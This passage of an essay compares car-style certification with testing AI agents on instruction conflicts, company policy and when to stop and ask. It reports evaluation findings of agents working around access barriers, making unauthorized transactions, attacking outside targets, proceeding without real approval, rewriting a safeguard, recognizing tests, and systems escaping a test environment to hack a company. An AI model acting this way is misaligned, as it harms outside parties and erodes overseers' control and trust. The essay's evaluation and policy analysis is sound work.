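Current models do very well on some tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. It also withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about two in every 1,000 attacks would still work, and attackers can keep trying. In a harder set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack on agents can also reach more targets at once than an impostor in a reflective vest who misleads the cars on one street, because a single email can go to every agent in a company.

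Like the cut-in formula, these tests have the strength that their designers choose the correct result in advance. They measure how reliably a model applies a ranking, but they can't show whether the ranking is good or what the model should do when two instructions come from the same level.

### Following a company's policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents as customer-service staff. One AI model plays a customer, and the agent has to talk to the customer, use the company's software and follow the company's written policy. At the end, the testers compare the company's database with the state it should be in. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each designed to have one correct outcome under the policy, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. An agent that breaks the policy scores zero even if the customer gets what they asked for, according to *How Can Input Reformulation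 Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025).

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, which credits a task only if the agent gets it right in all k attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks and scored below 25% on pass^8 in retail. Those results are too old to describe current agents, but the measure is still useful because a shop needs an agent to refuse improper refunds consistently.

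*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the test's successor, τ²-bench, divides tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act correctly. An agent therefore can't pass by refusing everything. This is an improvement on the EU's blocked-lane test, which a car could pass by stopping and staying stopped.

*J-tau* (2026) criticizes the original benchmark for still containing tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single correct result, and for a scoring method that inflates some models' scores. These are real defects, but requiring a single correct result also excludes cases where sensible people would disagree. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent obeys a clear policy than that it has normative judgment.

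### Stopping to ask

OpenAI's own release tests come closer to the question of when an agent should stop. In one, the agent meets a barrier during a task, such as an error message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Another test uses simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Giving the agent a written policy on when to get the user's approval reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% of the relevant cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 38.0% to 7.4%.

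These figures support writing the rules down. But every task in the workplace test can be finished safely, so the test leaves out the hardest cases. A similar driving test would put the car behind a van only on streets where a broken line allows it to pass.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how GPT-6 Astra behaved when the limits were less clear. The model had to solve difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

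GPT-6 Astra often tried to ask permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognizing that they were automated. German law requires a car that stops because of a rule conflict to wait for a technical supervisor to release the maneuver. An agent that asks permission but proceeds without a real answer lacks the second part of that safeguard, which is waiting for approval. GPT-6 Astra also often considered that its environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

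### When written principles conflict

Developers write specifications for how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes the largest attempt to find where these specifications stop giving guidance. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from twelve leading models. For example, a model might have to choose between respecting a user's decision and protecting that user from a bad one.

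The researchers looked for scenarios in which the models gave very different answers. The models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in these scenarios. Some principles contradicted each other, others were open to several readings, and some were too coarse to separate a good response from a mediocre one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that even models trained on the same specification disagreed. It adds that whoever or whatever ranks the answers during training must then settle the conflict, with a lot of discretion.

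This is the closest equivalent to the search for conflicting pairs among China's 398 traffic criteria, and it takes less work because machines can write the scenarios. But disagreement among the models only indicates where a specification may be unclear. It would not reveal a bad choice that all twelve models made, and the method does not determine which value should have come first.

### A flight, a travel policy and an email

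Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to book her flight home from a conference. She wants the direct flight on Thursday evening so that she can see her son before school on Friday. It costs €420, but her employer's policy, which is in the agent's system instructions, limits fares to €300 unless a manager approves more. The only cheaper flight that evening costs €260 and has a stopover until morning. While looking up the dates, the agent also reads an email from the conference organizer asking all speakers to stay until Friday afternoon, so no booking can satisfy Ana, her employer and the organizer.

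| In the booking | Counterpart on the road | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's wish | A passenger's choice of destination | A passenger doesn't choose how the car drives, but Ana's wish concerns the very details in dispute |
| The employer's policy | Traffic law | The policy is private, differs between employers, and a manager can waive it for one trip |
| The organizer's email | A person in a vest waving the car on | The person has to be at the scene, while an email can come from anyone, anywhere |
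| Leaving the flight unbooked | Waiting behind the van | The fare may rise or the flight may sell out |

The usual ranking of instructions gives a partial answer. The employer's policy outranks Ana's wish, and the email comes last, so the agent may not simply buy the €420 ticket. But the agent should not ignore the email, because if the organizer has moved Ana's talk to Friday, a Thursday flight defeats the purpose of the trip. Similarly, the van's driver has no authority to lift the ban on crossing the line, but may know that something is coming.

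Suppose a second email arrives, this one from the employer's travel office, raising the limit to €450 for the week. The office has authority over the policy, but its message arrives through the lowest-ranking channel. An agent that ranks instructions only by channel would ignore the email, while one that trusts anything signed "travel office" would also obey a forgery. Driverless cars have the same problem distinguishing officers from impostors. An employer could avoid it by setting up a channel in advance for exceptions to its travel policy, as California does for geofencing messages.

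A good human assistant would probably tell Ana about the limit and the organizer's request, ask her manager about the extra €120, and hold the fare in the meantime if the airline allowed it. The tests of instruction conflicts would check that the agent didn't obey the email, and a policy test could check that it stayed under €300. An agent that booked the overnight stopover without telling anyone could pass both.

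### What could carry over from the road

The lessons that follow are inferences from car regulation, since nobody has yet shown that car-style approval would make agents safer.

An approval file for an agent could name who may instruct it, on what subjects and through which channels. For Ana's agent, the list would include Ana, her manager for exceptions to the fare limit, and the travel office for changes to the limit. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that explicit limits greatly reduce the problem, at least with that model, but don't eliminate it.

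Developers and employers could also publish how they rank their rules, as Censi and colleagues suggest for cars. Ranking system instructions above user instructions isn't enough, because many conflicts arise between two principles in the same document. An authority could run a few thousand scenarios through several models, pick the ones where the responses differ most, and ask the developer to write down how each should be decided. The public could then challenge those decisions. An employer may have good reasons to keep its travel policy private, but it could still show the ranking to its staff and the auditor.

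Tests should cover justified exceptions as well as compliance. In Ana's case, an examiner could repeat the request for the €420 flight four times: with no approval, with a genuine approval from her manager, with a forged one, and under a policy that allows higher fares when the alternative means traveling overnight. An agent that never spends more than €300 would get two right. This would measure Jain's "laziness" as well as overreach. The examiner needs to know only the policy and the approvals, not how the software works.

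People outside the company also need a way to report violations. California's police can send a notice to a car's manufacturer, but an airline clerk who sees an agent make and cancel forty reservations may not know whose agent it is. Agents that deal with strangers could carry an identifier, like a car's registration plate, that names the business deploying them and gives an address for complaints. The business would have to keep records long enough to investigate. False reports would be a nuisance, as they are with drivers.

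### Where agents differ from cars

The most basic difference is that a general agent has no bounded domain like a car's operational design domain (ODD). An agent may book a flight and then edit a contract, and success at the first task is little evidence of success at the second. OpenAI similarly cautions that a model might show no failures in the company's tests and still disregard restrictions in other settings.

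Agents also lack an agreed rulebook. Everyone on a road must follow the same traffic code, even though it has gaps. Ana's agent has to deal with her employer's policy, the airline's terms, data protection law and perhaps the customs of her profession. Legislatures wrote some of these rules, and a manager wrote others quickly. Engineers could estimate how many rules would cover driving in Massachusetts, but it is hard to see how anyone could do the same for office work.

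The UN rules include model drivers, but nobody has a comparable model of an attentive assistant, because employers disagree about how much an assistant should do without asking. For a narrow job such as booking travel, examiners could build a substitute by giving the same 200 bookings to experienced travel staff and seeing how often they agree. The agent would have to match the staff wherever they agreed, and the employer would have to decide the cases where they didn't. Even then, as with learner drivers, the test wouldn't measure what the staff had learned outside work about whom to trust.

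Crashes are also easier to count than bad decisions by agents, because observers can agree on whether two vehicles touched. The nearest equivalent to a crash count may be OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which another AI system flagged serious misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra in 34, or 0.063%, about half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags, but each flag is an opinion about what the agent should have done. In one flagged case, a user asked for emergency changes to go live from an unreviewed version of the code, and when a safeguard blocked this, the agent rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. Engineers might disagree about whether the agent committed a serious breach or did what the user had asked.

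Finally, an agent often has no equivalent of a minimal risk condition. A faulty car is nearly always safer at the roadside. If an agent stops before booking Ana's flight, the delay costs little for an hour and perhaps €100 by the next day. If it stops halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, some patients could have two appointments and others none. A designer can sometimes create a safe stop, for example by keeping the old appointment system running until a person has checked the new one. An authority could reasonably require this wherever possible.

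### The case for certifying agents

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. The paper proposes imposing legal duties directly on the agents. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few laws into code, but current models can read laws and reason about them.

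This would supply part of the missing rulebook, the part that matters most when an agent might otherwise help an official commit a crime. It would help less with everyday conflicts, since no law determines whether Ana should take the stopover. Experience with cars also suggests that a duty to obey the law needs exceptions. An agent with a strict duty might cause problems similar to that of a law-abiding car holding up an ambulance.

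A different proposal is to certify how much independence an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suggests basing certificates on five levels defined by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who only watches it. The scheme resembles the levels of driving automation and would help a buyer know how closely to supervise an agent. A certificate for a high level would still need evidence that the agent can be trusted to work with little supervision.

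Some developers also want common standards. OpenAI has promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and supports compatible international methods for measuring capabilities and managing risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for independent monitoring of models during development and for industry-wide and global regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown.

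### Doubts about testing judgment

David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who wants a pause in AI development, thinks that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely and that developers have "only unreliable heuristics, not principled solutions" for predicting or preventing misbehavior. Krueger is also one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal for AI safety cases. These positions are consistent, because asking developers for a convincing safety argument can also reveal that nobody has one yet.

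A more specific doubt is whether tests are informative when models recognize them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so considers it a setback when a more capable model only matches its predecessor's scores.

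Car regulators have faced a cruder form of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when the software detected an emissions test, and researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for agents would be to check a random sample of their real work, with safeguards for users' privacy. This is another reason to keep examining agents after they are approved.

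Frequent model releases would make certification difficult in practice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, planned its successor for October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If certification took six months, most customers would have stopped using the model by the time it was certified.

Certifying a particular use instead of a general model could avoid some of these problems. This too is an inference from driverless cars, which authorities approve only for a system's ODD. Ana's employer could restrict its agent to booking sites, the company calendar and a payment card with a €500 limit. Examiners could stage a few hundred requests, forged approvals and conflicting emails, and repeat the tests whenever the employer changed the underlying model. The results would be evidence about a defined job, though they would apply only to that job.

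The limits would have to hold even if the agent tried to get around them. Unlike a driverless car, an agent could do this by hacking into another company's computers. In July 2026, as Sunil recounts, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI systems had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An examiner would therefore need to attack the access controls and the €500 payment limit, and make sure that the bank, not the agent, enforces that limit.
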